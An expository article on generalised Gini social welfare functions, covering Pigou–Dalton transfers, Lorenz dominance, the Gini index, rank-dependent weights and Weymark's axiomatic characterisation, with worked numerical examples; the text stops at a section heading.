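# Generalised Gini social welfare functions and the inequality-averse choice rules built on them

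## Measuring welfare and inequality across a group

In welfare economics, a generalised Gini social welfare function is a formula for judging how well a group is doing as a whole. To apply it, one sorts people by income or another measure of how they are faring, multiplies each person's level by a weight that depends only on their place in the order, and adds up the results. Worse-off people never get a smaller weight than better-off people. The name comes from the Gini index, the best-known statistic of income inequality. In 1981, the economist John Weymark showed which axioms lead to the formula. Later economists applied the same concern for the worse off to the problem of which outcome a group should choose from those it can actually reach.

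### Distributions and how to rank them

Suppose three people have incomes of 10, 4 and 1. Economists write this as the vector (10, 4, 1) and call it a distribution, a list with one number for each of the n people in the group. The numbers may be incomes or utilities, meaning people's levels of well-being. Trannoy and Weymark (2007) point out in *Dominance Criteria for Critical-Level Generalized Utilitarianism* that they could also be wealth or any other attribute measured on a single scale. Incomes share a unit, but adding people's utilities, or asking whose is lower, makes sense only if utilities are comparable between people.

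Rank 1 is the best-off person and rank n the worst-off, so (10, 4, 1) is already in rank order. Many economists, including Bossert and Dutta (2018) in *The measurement of welfare change*, instead start from the lowest income. The two conventions are equivalent, but weights that increase with rank under one decrease with rank under the other.

A social welfare function gives each distribution a number, with higher numbers for socially better distributions. The function is usually required to be anonymous, meaning that swapping who gets what doesn't change the number, so (10, 4, 1) and (1, 10, 4) score the same. Gajdos (2001), in *Les fondements axiomatiques de la mesure normative des inégalités*, calls this requirement impartiality and treats it as the least that any idea of justice demands.

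The utilitarian function adds up the levels. It gives (10, 4, 1) a score of 15 and (6, 5, 3) a score of 14, so it ranks the first higher. The maximin function uses only the level of the worst-off person, so it scores the first distribution 1 and the second 3, and ranks the second higher. Economists began to take maximin seriously alongside the sum largely because of the philosopher John Rawls, whose difference principle of 1971 gives priority to the worst off. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice*, they took longer to notice that Rawls meant the principle for "primary goods", such as rights, opportunities and income, and not for utilities.

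### Transfers from richer to poorer

The sum and maximin rank outcomes differently when raising the lowest welfare level reduces the total. Redistribution that leaves the total unchanged is an easier case. In *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes*, which started much of the field, the British economist Hugh Dalton (1920) argued that a transfer from a richer to a poorer person reduces inequality so long as it does not more than reverse their positions. He referred to a similar idea in the work of A. C. Pigou, and economists now call a transfer from a richer to a poorer person that narrows the gap between them a Pigou–Dalton transfer.

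Moving 2 units from the richest to the poorest person in (10, 4, 1) gives (8, 4, 3) and shrinks the gap between them from 9 to 5. The transfer has its greatest effect at 4.5 units, half the original gap, which leaves the two equal. Moving 9 units would swap their positions. Bossert and Dutta's formal definition allows transfers only up to the halfway point, which is stricter than Dalton's wording, but the difference disappears under anonymity. For example, moving 6 units gives (4, 4, 7), which is a reordering of (7, 4, 4), the result of moving 3 units.

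A welfare function is Schur-concave if it never falls when a Pigou–Dalton transfer takes place or when people swap places. (Some economists, including Bossert and Dutta, write "S-concave".) The sum is Schur-concave, and it stays at 15 when a transfer changes (10, 4, 1) to (8, 4, 3). The minimum is too, and the same transfer raises it from 1 to 3. Median income, a common summary of how a country is doing, is not Schur-concave. If the middle person in (10, 4, 1) gives 1 unit to the poorest, the distribution becomes (10, 3, 2) and the median drops from 4 to 3, even though the gap between giver and receiver has narrowed.

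A function can satisfy Schur-concavity without responding to transfers at all. Bossert and Dutta impose the strict version, under which every such transfer must raise welfare. This excludes the sum, which never responds, and maximin, which does not respond when the richest person in (10, 4, 1) gives 1 unit to the middle one, because the poorest stays at 1.

### Lorenz curves and dominance

Two real distributions seldom differ by a single transfer. The Lorenz curve, which M. O. Lorenz proposed early in the twentieth century, allows comparison of distributions that differ by more than one. It plots the share of total income received by each fraction of the population, counting from the poorest. In (10, 4, 1), the poorest third has 1 of the 15 units, or 6.7%, and the poorest two thirds have 5, or 33.3%. With perfect equality the curve would be a straight diagonal. The transfer to (8, 4, 3) raises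 the two shares to 20% and 46.7%, which brings the curve closer to the diagonal.

Shares do not reflect the size of the total, however. Compared with (10, 4, 1), the distribution (12, 5, 1) gives two people more and nobody less, yet the poorest third's share falls to 5.6% and the Lorenz curve is lower at that point. A welfare ranking needs the amounts themselves, so generalised Lorenz dominance compares sums instead of shares. One distribution dominates another if, for every k from 1 to n, its k worst-off people together have at least as much as the k worst-off people in the other.

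| Distribution | Worst-off person | Two worst-off together | All three together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1) | 1 | 5 | 15 |
| (8, 4, 3) | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| (12, 5, 1) | 1 | 6 | 18 |
| (6, 5, 3) | 3 | 8 | 14 |

Both (8, 4, 3) and (12, 5, 1) dominate (10, 4, 1), the first because it divides the same total more evenly and the second because it gives two people more and nobody less. Neither (10, 4, 1) nor (6, 5, 3) dominates the other, since (6, 5, 3) gives more to the worst-off person and to the worst-off two combined but has a smaller total.

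One distribution generalised Lorenz dominates another exactly when every increasing Schur-concave welfare function ranks the first at least as high as the second. "Increasing" means that welfare rises when someone gains and nobody loses. Bossert and Dutta credit this theorem to Anthony Shorrocks and Nanak Kakwani, who reached it independently in 1983 and 1984 by extending earlier work on distributions with equal means. Trannoy and Weymark trace a version for groups of fixed size to a 1949 paper by Tomić.

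The theorem shows that people who disagree about how much inequality matters can still agree on some comparisons. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) describe this as a "unanimity" ordering, which includes only the rankings shared by every admissible welfare function. It leaves pairs such as (10, 4, 1) and (6, 5, 3) unranked because the functions disagree about them. Ranking every pair requires choosing a particular function, which takes further value judgements.

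### The Gini index

Statisticians went about things differently and looked for a single number that summarises inequality. The Italian statistician Corrado Gini published his in 1912, and it rests on the gaps between pairs of people. Take the absolute difference in income for every ordered pair, counting each person paired with himself or herself as zero, and average over all n² pairs. This average is the mean difference, Δ. In the form that Xu (2004), in *How Has the Literature on Gini's Index Evolved*, gives, the Gini index divides it by twice the mean income μ:

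G = Δ / (2μ)

For the incomes (10, 4, 1), the gaps are 6, 9 and 3, which add up to 18. Each gap occurs twice among the nine ordered pairs, so the mean difference is Δ = 36/9 = 4. The mean income is 5, so the Gini index is G = 4/(2 × 5) = 0.4, where zero would mean perfect equality. G also equals twice the area between the Lorenz curve and the diagonal. Here the area under the curve is 0.3 and the area under the diagonal is 0.5, so twice the difference is 0.4.

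Half the mean difference, without dividing by the mean, is the absolute Gini index, which is 2 for (10, 4, 1). Bossert, D'Ambrosio and Weber (2020), in *Distance-based social index numbers*, recall Shlomo Yitzhaki's observation that this index is the group's average deprivation, where a person's deprivation is the sum of the gaps to everyone richer, divided by the size of the group. The poorest person is 9 and 3 below the other two and has a deprivation of 4, the middle person is 6 below the richest and has a deprivation of 2, and the richest has none, so the average is 2.

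Dalton tested a number of statistics against the principle of transfers, and Gini's mean difference passed. The mean deviation, which averages everyone's distance from the mean, did badly. When the middle person in (10, 4, 1) gives 1 unit to the poorest, the distances from the mean of 5 change from 5, 1 and 4 to 5, 2 and 3. Their average stays the same because both people remain below the mean. The same transfer lowers the Gini index from 0.4 to about 0.36.

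### Reading inequality off a welfare function

Passing Dalton's test doesn't explain why an index matters or why to choose it over another that also passes. Dalton argued that inequality matters because it reduces total welfare, much as uneven rainfall over farmland matters because it reduces the crop. Assuming that everyone draws well-being from income in the same way, and less from each extra unit, he proposed measuring inequality by dividing the total welfare attainable under equality by the actual total.

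However, this ratio depends on how one measures welfare. If a person's welfare is the natural logarithm of income, the ratio for incomes (10, 4, 1) is about 1.31. Adding 1 to everybody's welfare lowers the ratio to about 1.17, even though this addition changes no comparison between distributions of three people.

Serge-Christophe Kolm, Anthony Atkinson and Amartya Sen found a way round this between 1969 and 1973 by measuring the loss in income. Kolm came first, though Aaberge (2017) recounts that Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own. Their method has three steps:

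1. Choose a welfare function W that satisfies anonymity and is averse to inequality.
2. Find the equal-equivalent income e, the amount that would give the same welfare as the actual distribution if everybody had it. For three people this means W(e, e, e) = W(10, 4, 1).
3. Define the inequality index as I = 1 − e/μ.

The index is the share of total income that the group could give up without losing welfare if its members shared the rest equally. With the sum of logarithms as the welfare function, e is about 3.42 for (10, 4, 1), and adding 1 to everybody's welfare does not change it. Inequality is therefore about 0.32, or nearly a third of total income. The utilitarian sum of incomes gives e = 5 and an inequality of zero, and maximin gives e = 1 and an inequality of 0.8. The distribution is the same in all three cases, so the differences come entirely from the welfare function.

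The meaning of the index depends on whether the numbers are incomes or utilities. A utilitarian who believes that utility is the logarithm of income will arrive at the index of 0.32 without objecting to inequality of utility. The figure then reflects only an empirical belief that extra income adds less to the utility of the rich. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers it a misnomer to call such an index ethical, and applies the term only when the welfare function itself is averse to inequality in well-being.

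In a passage that Gajdos quotes, Atkinson hoped that economists would reject measures such as the Gini index and consider directly what properties they wanted a welfare function to have. The Gini index remained in use, partly because others worked in the opposite direction, from the index to the welfare function. In *Measures of relative equality and their meaning in terms of social welfare*, Blackorby and Donaldson (1978) asked which welfare function underlies an index already in use, including the Gini.

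If I = 1 − e/μ, then e = μ(1 − I), so an index and a mean determine an equal-equivalent income, which can serve as a welfare score. For (10, 4, 1) the Gini index gives 5 × 0.6 = 3, which is the mean less the absolute Gini of 2. Anyone who accepts this score must regard (10, 4, 1) as exactly as good as (3, 3, 3), although the total falls from 15 to 9. For (6, 5, 3) the Gini index is 1/7 and the score is 4, so the Gini function ranks (6, 5, 3) above (10, 4, 1), a pair that dominance could not rank. This function is linear in incomes once people are in rank order, as Ebert (1997) notes in *Linear Inequality Concepts and Social Welfare*, and it puts larger weights on lower incomes. Generalised Gini functions keep that form and let the weights vary.

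### Ranking distributions and choosing among them

The axioms that single out welfare functions of this kind concern how to rank any two distributions, whether or not either could be achieved.

A group that has to make a decision must choose among the distributions it can reach. Suppose three people can achieve only (10, 4, 1), (6, 5, 3) or (3.5, 3.5, 3.5). The utilitarian sum selects the first, the Gini function the second and maximin the third. Economists call the set of reachable utility vectors the feasible set, and usually measure each person's utility as the gain over what he or she would get without an agreement. A choice rule picks one or more vectors from every feasible set.

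A ranking yields a choice rule whenever the feasible set contains a best element, because the rule can choose that element. But not every choice rule comes from a ranking. Someone may have good reasons for a definite choice from each feasible set, even though no single ranking makes all those choices best. Such a rule has no welfare function from which to infer an attitude to inequality, so inequality aversion has to be defined on the choices themselves.

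## How a generalised Gini function scores a distribution

### The weights behind the Gini index

The Gini welfare score, the mean less the absolute Gini index, is also a weighted sum of the levels. To find the weights, start from the absolute Gini index, which equals the sum of the gaps between all pairs of people divided by n². Someone at rank i has n − i people below and i − 1 people above, so in the sum of gaps that person's level appears n − i times with a plus sign and i − 1 times with a minus sign. The mean gives every level a weight of 1/n, or n/n². Subtracting the absolute index from the mean leaves a weight of (2i − 1)/n² at rank i:

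W = [x₁ + 3x₂ + 5x₃ + … + (2n − 1)xₙ] / n²

Here x₁ is the level of the best-off person and xₙ that of the worst-off. The weight on xᵢ is (2i − 1)/n², and the weights add up to 1 because the first n odd numbers add up to n². For (10, 4, 1) the weights are 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, and the score is (10 + 12 + 5)/9 = 3. Dividing the score by the mean, 5, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the Gini index, 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

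The odd numbers count how often each income is the lower of two drawn at random, with replacement, from the group. With three people there are nine equally likely draws. The lower income is 10 in one of them, 4 in three and 1 in five, so its average is 27/9 = 3. This works for any distribution because the gap between two incomes equals their sum less twice the smaller one, an identity Xu uses in one derivation of the index. Averaging over all draws gives Δ = 2μ − 2W, so W = μ − Δ/2.

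### Letting the weights vary

Nothing in the idea of favouring the worse off singles out the odd numbers. Weymark (1981), in *Generalized gini inequality indices*, allowed any weights that never decrease from the best off to the worst off:

W(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, with 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ and a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = 1

According to a short history in Tibiletti and Subramanian's *Inequality aversion and the extended Gini* (2014), the paper had already circulated as a University of British Columbia discussion paper in 1979.

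Equal weights give the mean, which ranks distributions among a fixed number of people as the utilitarian sum does. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person gives maximin. Every other generalised Gini function lies between these extremes, and shifting the weights from one extreme towards the other can reverse the ranking of two distributions.

| Weights, best off first | Score of (10, 4, 1) | Score of (6, 5, 3) |
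|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 (mean) | 5 | 4.67 |
| 1/9, 3/9, 5/9 (Gini) | 3 | 4 |
| 0, 1/2, 1/2 (average of the two worst off) | 2.5 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 1 (maximin) | 1 | 3 |

Weights depend only on rank, so the poorest person in (10, 4, 1) would keep the Gini weight of 5/9 if their income rose to 3.9. The order in which two tied people are ranked doesn't affect the score.

Making the weights add up to 1 is a useful convention. It gives (3, 3, 3) a score of 3, so the score of any distribution is also its equal-equivalent income. Multiplying all the weights by a positive number would change the scores but not the ranking.

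Authors who sort from the worst off up list the same weights in reverse, so rank i becomes rank n − i + 1. Nguyen and Weng (2018), in *An Efficient Primal-Dual Algorithm for Fair Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, write the Gini weights this way, as (2(n − i) + 1)/n², which for three people are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9. Computer scientists call any weighted sum of sorted numbers an ordered weighted average. This class is wider because the weights need not favour the worse off, and it includes the maximum and the median. Nguyen and Weng also call the welfare function a "generalized Gini index", so a higher index is better in their paper, while economists usually keep "index" for the measure of inequality, where higher is worse.

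Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, give the Gini weights as (n − i + 1)/n, where i is a person's rank counting from the worst off. For three people, these weights are in the ratio 3:2:1 instead of 5:3:1. The 3:2:1 sum is half the 5:3:1 sum plus half the total, so the two sums rank distributions with the same total in the same way. Do and Usunier use their weights for such distributions, in which a fixed amount of exposure is divided among the items on a recommendation platform. When totals differ, the rankings can disagree. For example, the 3:2:1 weights rank (10, 4, 1) above (3.2, 3.2, 3.2), but the 5:3:1 weights rank it below.

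### The smallest weighted sum

The weights apply to people in sorted order, which makes the function awkward to handle because the order changes from one distribution to the next. The function can also be written without sorting, as the smallest weighted sum over all possible ways of assigning the weights a₁, …, aₙ to the n people, one weight each.

The Gini weights for three people, 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, can be assigned to the values in (10, 4, 1) in six ways. The weighted sums are 27/9, 33/9, 39/9, 51/9, 57/9 and 63/9, and the smallest, 27/9 = 3, is the Gini score.

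The proof compares pairs of people. Suppose an assignment gives a richer person, with level r, a larger weight b than the weight s of a poorer person with level p. Swapping their two weights changes the sum by

(sr + bp) − (br + sp) = −(b − s)(r − p)

which is negative. As long as a richer person has a larger weight than a poorer one, then, some swap lowers the sum. The swaps come to an end only when weights rise as levels fall, and this is the assignment in the definition.

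The function is therefore concave, meaning that the average of two distributions scores at least as much as the average of their scores. For any two distributions x and y, some assignment of weights gives their person-by-person average its smallest weighted sum, which is its score. The weighted sum is linear when the assignment is fixed, so this score is halfway between the sums that the same assignment gives for x and y. Those sums are at least as large as the scores of x and y, which are their smallest sums over all assignments. The same argument works for mixtures in other proportions.

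(10, 4, 1) and (1, 4, 10) both have a Gini score of 3. Their average is (5.5, 4, 5.5), which scores 42/9, or about 4.67. Averaging raises the score because the two distributions favour different people. When two distributions are comonotonic, meaning that one ordering of the people sorts both, the same assignment of weights to people gives the smallest sum for each, so the score of their average equals the average of their scores. For example, (10, 4, 1) and (6, 5, 3) score 3 and 4, and their average, (8, 4.5, 2), scores 3.5.

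Concavity matters in practice when a group can share out chances of getting a resource. Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, study a decision-maker who repeatedly gives out a few identical resources, such as tutoring slots in a school district. Suppose there are three pupils and one slot, which is worth 9 to whoever gets it. Every possible outcome is a reordering of (9, 0, 0) and has a Gini score of 1. A fair lottery gives each pupil an expected value of 3, and (3, 3, 3) scores 3. Pardeshi and colleagues apply welfare functions to these expected values. If they applied maximin to the outcomes instead, every allocation in which somebody misses out would score zero.

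### Totals of the worst off

A second rewriting connects the function to generalised Lorenz dominance. Let T₁ be the level of the worst-off person, T₂ the total of the two worst off, and so on up to Tₙ, the total for the whole group. Then

W = b₁T₁ + b₂T₂ + … + bₙTₙ, where bₖ = aₙ₋ₖ₊₁ − aₙ₋ₖ and a₀ = 0

Each coefficient bₖ is the difference between the weights at two neighbouring ranks. The person at rank i is among the k worst-off whenever k is at least n − i + 1. The coefficients of the totals that include this person add up to (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) + (aᵢ₋₁ − aᵢ₋₂) + … + (a₁ − 0). All the terms cancel except aᵢ, so the formula gives the person the correct weight.

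With three people and the Gini weights, the coefficients are 2/9, 2/9 and 1/9. For (10, 4, 1), the running totals from the worst off upwards are 1, 5 and 15, so the score is (2 + 10 + 15)/9, which is again 3.

No coefficient is negative, because the weights never decrease with rank. If every total in one distribution is at least as large as the matching total in another, its score is therefore at least as high, so every generalised Gini function respects generalised Lorenz dominance. For example, (8, 4, 3) and (12, 5, 1) both dominate (10, 4, 1) and have higher Gini scores, about 3.89 and 3.56.

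Conversely, if every generalised Gini function ranks one distribution at least as high as another, the first dominates the second. For any k, a function that gives each of the k worst-off people a weight of 1/k and everybody else zero is a generalised Gini function, because its weights never increase as people get better off. Its score is Tₖ/k, so the first distribution's Tₖ is at least as large as the second's for every k. All increasing Schur-concave functions therefore agree on a ranking exactly when all generalised Gini functions, a far smaller class, agree on it.

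Any generalised Gini score is also a weighted average of Tₖ/k, the mean level among the k worst off, across all values of k. In (10, 4, 1) these means are 1, 2.5 and 5, and the Gini function gives them weights of 2/9, 4/9 and 3/9. The score therefore always lies between the lowest level and the overall mean. Plotting Tₖ/n against the fraction k/n of the group gives the generalised Lorenz curve, which for this distribution has heights of 1/3, 5/3 and 5. The area under it is 1.5, half the Gini score, and *The Social Welfare Implications of the Zenga Index* (2020) defines Gini welfare as twice this area.

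Do and Usunier study which outcomes these functions can select when a platform recommends items to users and aims to be fair to both. They prove that every undominated recommendation policy, taking users and items together, maximises some combination of two generalised Gini functions, one for users and one for items. Functions that instead add up a fixed power of each individual's level do not in general select all of these policies, even if the power is varied.

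The proof needs a convex set of policies, meaning one that contains every mixture of its members. Do and Usunier get this by allowing random rankings. Without mixtures the result can fail. Suppose the only possible outcomes for two people are (10, 0), (7.5, 1) and (4, 4), none of which dominates another. If the better-off person has weight a and the worse-off person has weight 1 − a, the scores are 10a, 1 + 6.5a and 4. The middle option beats the first only if a is below 0.29 and beats the last only if a is above 0.46, so no generalised Gini function selects it.

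### Transfers and the order of the weights

The requirement that weights never decrease with rank is exactly what the Pigou–Dalton principle demands of a rank-weighted sum.

One direction is quick to prove. Suppose the weights decrease somewhere, so that the person at rank i has a larger weight than the person just below. If there is a gap between these two people, moving a small amount t from the richer to the poorer without changing anyone's rank changes the score by t(aᵢ₊₁ − aᵢ). This is negative, so the score falls even though the transfer narrows the gap. The median, with weights of 0, 1 and 0 for three people, fails in this way.

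Now suppose the weights never decrease. If a transfer changes the rank order, the simple calculation above no longer applies, but concavity covers this case. When a person with r gives t to a person with p, and t is no more than the gap r − p, the result is a mixture of the original distribution and the same distribution with these two people's levels swapped. The swapped version gets a share of t/(r − p). For example, moving 2 units from the richest to the poorest in (10, 4, 1) gives (8, 4, 3), which is 7/9 of (10, 4, 1) plus 2/9 of (1, 4, 10). The original and swapped distributions have the same score because the function is anonymous, so by concavity the mixture scores at least as much.

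If the weights increase strictly from each rank to the next, every transfer that narrows a gap raises the score. If two ranks share a weight, a transfer between them that leaves the order unchanged has no effect on the score. Nguyen and Weng reserve the name "generalised Gini" for the strict case with all weights positive. If a₁ = 0, extra income for the richest person adds nothing to the score as long as that person stays the richest.

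Gajdos (2002), in *Measuring Inequalities without Linearity in Envy*, gives the reasoning without any weights, starting from a tax. Suppose the government must take 1 unit from either the middle or the poorest person in (10, 4, 1). A planner who would rather take it from the middle person prefers (10, 3, 1) to (10, 4, 0). Giving the poorest person 1 unit in both cases leaves everyone's rank unchanged. If it also leaves the preference unchanged, the planner prefers (10, 3, 2) to (10, 4, 1). Because a Pigou–Dalton transfer turns (10, 4, 1) into (10, 3, 2), the planner's preference about who should bear a loss then implies a preference for redistribution.

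The gain from a transfer depends on how far apart the two people are in rank, not on the gap between their incomes. In the distribution (10, 4, 1), moving half a unit from the richest to the middle person raises the Gini score by 1/9, and so does moving it from the middle to the poorest, although the first income gap is twice as large.

### Two people and a kink

For two people, the function can be drawn on a graph with the first person's level on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical. The diagonal contains the equal distributions, and an indifference curve joins all the distributions with the same score. Where the first person is better off, the score is a₁ times the first level plus a₂ times the second, so the curve is a straight line with slope −a₁/a₂. Where the second person is better off, the weights swap and the slope is −a₂/a₁. The two lines meet in a kink on the diagonal.

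The Gini weights for two people are 1/4 and 3/4, so each indifference curve has a slope of −1/3 on one side of the diagonal and −3 on the other. The curve through (3, 3) runs through (6, 2) to (12, 0) on one side and through (2, 6) to (0, 12) on the other. Equal weights would give a straight line with slope −1, and maximin gives a right angle. The equal-equivalent income of any point is the income at which its curve meets the diagonal. In Xu's example, the Gini curve through incomes of 2 and 5 meets the diagonal at 2.75, compared with a mean of 3.5.

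Because of the kink, moving a small amount d from one person to the other, starting from (3, 3), lowers the Gini score by d/2. Under a smooth function such as the sum of logarithms, the first small moves away from equality barely lower the score. For (3.1, 2.9), the equal-equivalent income is 2.95 under the Gini function and about 2.998 under the sum of logarithms.

Further out the lines are straight, so the rate of exchange is constant. The richer person must gain 3 units to make up for each unit the poorer person loses, whether they start at (4, 2) or (11, 1). The required gain is larger under the Gini function when there are more people. The richest of three must gain 5 units for each unit the poorest loses, and the richest of n must gain 2n − 1, provided nobody changes rank.

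In larger groups there is a flat piece for each possible rank order, and the pieces meet wherever two people tie, even if the rest of the distribution is unequal. These creases make the function harder to maximise by computer, because methods that follow a slope need one at every point. Do and Usunier smooth the function and gradually reduce the smoothing. Nguyen and Weng use a technique from Ogryczak and Śliwiński that replaces sorting with linear constraints, relying on the fact that Tₖ is the smallest total that any k people hold.

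### One function, two measures of inequality

Doubling everyone's level leaves the rank order and the weights alone, so it doubles the score. Adding 1 to everyone's level also preserves the order, and since the weights add up to 1 it adds exactly 1 to the score. In general, for any c > 0 and any d,

W(cx₁ + d, …, cxₙ + d) = cW(x₁, …, xₙ) + d

Pardeshi and colleagues compare generalised Gini functions with two other well-known families of welfare functions, each of which has only half of this property. Power means, such as the geometric mean that goes with the sum of logarithms, double when all levels double. But the geometric mean of (10, 4, 1) is about 3.42, and adding 1 to every level raises it to 4.79 instead of 4.42. Functions named after Serge-Christophe Kolm rise by 1 when all levels rise by 1. One of them, minus the logarithm of the average of e⁻ˣ, scores the same distribution at about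 2.05, and doubling every level raises the score to 3.10 instead of 4.10.

Thanks to both halves, a generalised Gini function yields two inequality indices:

- The relative index is R = 1 − W/μ. It stays the same when all levels rise in the same proportion.
- The absolute index is A = μ − W. It stays the same when all levels rise by the same amount.

A is the sum of (1/n − aᵢ)xᵢ over all ranks, and R is A/μ. With the Gini weights, A is the absolute Gini index and R is the ordinary Gini index.

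| Distribution | Mean | Gini score | Relative index | Absolute index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 4, 1) | 5 | 3 | 0.40 | 2 |
| (20, 8, 2) | 10 | 6 | 0.40 | 4 |
| (11, 5, 2) | 6 | 4 | 0.33 | 2 |

Someone who thinks that doubling all incomes leaves inequality unchanged will use the relative index, while someone who thinks the wider gaps matter will use the absolute one. They can still rank all distributions the same way, because they use the same welfare function. The relative index is the share of total income that the group could give up without losing welfare if the rest were divided equally. The absolute index is that amount per head, which for (10, 4, 1) is 2 with the Gini weights and 4 with maximin. The relative index makes sense only if the mean is positive, which may not hold when the numbers are utilities, but the absolute index has no such limit.

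The relative index need not reach 1 even when one person has everything. The score of such a distribution is a₁nμ, so the index is 1 − na₁, which for the Gini function is 1 − 1/n, or 2/3 with three people. Tibiletti and Subramanian divide the index by this largest possible value, which for (10, 4, 1) raises it from 0.4 to 0.6. They then express any distribution as a cake divided between two people, where the poorer person's share is half of 1 minus the rescaled index. By this measure, (10, 4, 1) is as unequal as a split of 80% to 20%. However, the rescaled index depends on the size of the group. If the population doubles to (10, 10, 4, 4, 1, 1), the ordinary Gini index remains at 0.4 but the rescaled one falls to 0.48.

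## Weymark's axioms and the proof that they fix the form

Weymark showed in 1981 that anyone who accepts a short list of conditions on how to rank distributions must rank them by a generalised Gini function, which is a weighted sum of ranked levels that gives the worse off more influence. The conditions leave only the weights to choose.

### Six axioms

The axioms apply to a ranking of distributions and assume no formula for it. x ≽ y means that distribution x is at least as good as distribution y, x ≻ y that x is better, and x ~ y that the two are equally good. Levels can be any non-negative numbers, and x + z is the distribution obtained by adding x and z person by person.

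1. Ordering. The ranking is complete, so x ≽ y or y ≽ x for any two distributions, and transitive, so x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z.
2. Continuity. If every distribution in a sequence is at least as good as x, so is the limit of the sequence, and likewise for "at most as good". In symbols, the sets {y : y ≽ x} and {y : x ≽ y} are closed.
3. Monotonicity. If everybody has more in x than in y, then x ≻ y.
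4. Anonymity. If y is a reordering of x, then x ~ y.
5. The Pigou–Dalton principle. If a Pigou–Dalton transfer turns x into y, then y ≽ x.
6. Comonotonic additivity. If x, y and z are comonotonic, then x ≽ y exactly when x + z ≽ y + z.

The theorem states that a ranking satisfies all six axioms if and only if there are weights 0 ≤ a₁ ≤ a₂ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, adding up to 1, such that x ≽ y exactly when W(x) ≥ W(y), where W is the generalised Gini function with those weights.

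Balasubramanian (2014), in *On weighted utilitarianism and an application*, repeats a suggestion by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that continuity relieves anxiety about slight errors in measuring how people are faring. Without it, an arbitrarily small error could reverse a clear verdict.

### Incomes from several sources

The proof depends mainly on the sixth axiom, which Weymark called "weak independence of income source". His reason for it was that people have several sources of income, such as wages, rent and dividends. If what each person receives from one source is the same under two policies, that source should not affect which policy is better.

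Suppose three people earn wages of (4, 2, 1) under one policy and (3, 2, 1.5) under another, and receive dividends of (6, 2, 0) under both. With Gini weights of 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9, the wages alone score 15/9 under the first policy and 16.5/9 under the second. Total incomes are (10, 4, 1) and (9, 4, 1.5), which score 27/9 and 28.5/9. The second policy scores higher by the same margin with or without the dividends, because they add 12/9 to both scores, so the two wage policies can be compared without knowing the dividends.

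The axiom covers this case because wages and dividends rank people in the same order. It does not apply to a source such as a means-tested benefit, which goes mostly to people with low wages.

### The proof

Anonymity makes every distribution exactly as good as its sorted version, with the best off first, so it is enough to rank sorted distributions. Sorted distributions are comonotonic, and the sum of two of them is also sorted, so comonotonic additivity applies to all of them.

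The next step is to give each sorted distribution x a score e(x), its equal-equivalent income, defined by x ~ (e(x), …, e(x)). By monotonicity, the equal distribution (c, …, c) is better than x when c is above the highest level in x, and no better than x when c is the lowest level, because x then gives everybody at least c. By continuity, (c, …, c) is exactly as good as x for some c in this range. There is only one such c, since monotonicity ranks equal distributions by their level. It follows that x ≽ y exactly when e(x) ≥ e(y).

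Comonotonic additivity now makes the score additive. Suppose a planner judges that (10, 4, 1) ~ (3, 3, 3) and (6, 5, 3) ~ (4, 4, 4). Adding (6, 5, 3) to both sides of the first judgement gives

(16, 9, 4) ~ (9, 8, 6)

and adding (3, 3, 3) to both sides of the second gives

(9, 8, 6) ~ (7, 7, 7)

By transitivity, (16, 9, 4) ~ (7, 7, 7), so the sum of the two distributions has a score of 3 + 4 = 7. The same two steps work for any sorted x and y, so e(x + y) = e(x) + e(y).

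Adding x to itself gives e(2x) = 2e(x), and repeating this gives e(mx) = me(x) for every positive whole number m. Replacing x with x/m gives e(x/m) = e(x)/m, so e(qx) = qe(x) for every positive fraction q. Continuity extends this to all positive multiples.

The last step cuts a distribution into layers. In (10, 4, 1), all three people have at least 1, the top two have 3 more than that, and the best off has another 6:

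(10, 4, 1) = 6 × (1, 0, 0) + 3 × (1, 1, 0) + 1 × (1, 1, 1)

The layers are sorted, so their scores add up:

e(10, 4, 1) = 6 × e(1, 0, 0) + 3 × e(1, 1, 0) + 1

In general, let uₖ be the distribution that gives 1 to each of the k best-off people and 0 to the rest. Any sorted x is the sum of (x₁ − x₂)u₁, (x₂ − x₃)u₂ and so on, ending with xₙuₙ. Collecting the terms that contain each level gives

e(x) = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, where aₖ = e(uₖ) − e(uₖ₋₁) and e(u₀) = 0

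The weight at rank k is the increase in the score when the person at that rank goes from 0 to 1 and everyone better off already has 1. The weights add up to e(uₙ) = 1.

The two remaining axioms restrict the weights. Nobody has less in uₖ than in uₖ₋₁, so monotonicity and continuity ensure that no weight is negative. A stronger monotonicity axiom, under which a gain for one person with no loss for anyone else is always an improvement, makes every weight positive and so excludes maximin. The Pigou–Dalton principle requires weights that never decrease from the best off to the worst off, for the reason given earlier for all rank-weighted sums. If every transfer that narrows a gap must be a strict improvement, as in Bossert and Dutta's version of the theorem, the weights must strictly increase.

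Conversely, every generalised Gini function satisfies the axioms. Comonotonic additivity holds because each person has the same weight in x, y and z, so adding z to x and to y raises both scores by W(z).

The proof also shows that n − 1 judgements by a planner are enough to fix the weights for n people. With three people, the planner only has to say which equal distributions are as good as (9, 0, 0) and (9, 9, 0). If these are (1, 1, 1) and (4, 4, 4), then e(1, 0, 0) = 1/9 and e(1, 1, 0) = 4/9, so the weights must be 1/9, 3/9 and 5/9. The axioms then settle every other comparison between distributions of three people.

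Bossert and Dutta give a more geometrical proof, which they describe as a shortened form of Weymark's. They assume from the start that multiplying two distributions by the same positive number does not change their ranking. Suppose (12, 0) ~ (3, 3). Halving both gives (6, 0) ~ (1.5, 1.5), and adding (1.5, 1.5) to both gives (7.5, 1.5) ~ (3, 3). So the midpoint of the original two distributions is as good as they are. Using other fractions instead of one half gives the other points between them, so indifference curves are straight wherever the order of the people stays the same. Scaling maps one line onto the next, so the lines are parallel, and parallel straight lines are the indifference curves of a weighted sum.

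### Why additivity stops at comonotonic distributions

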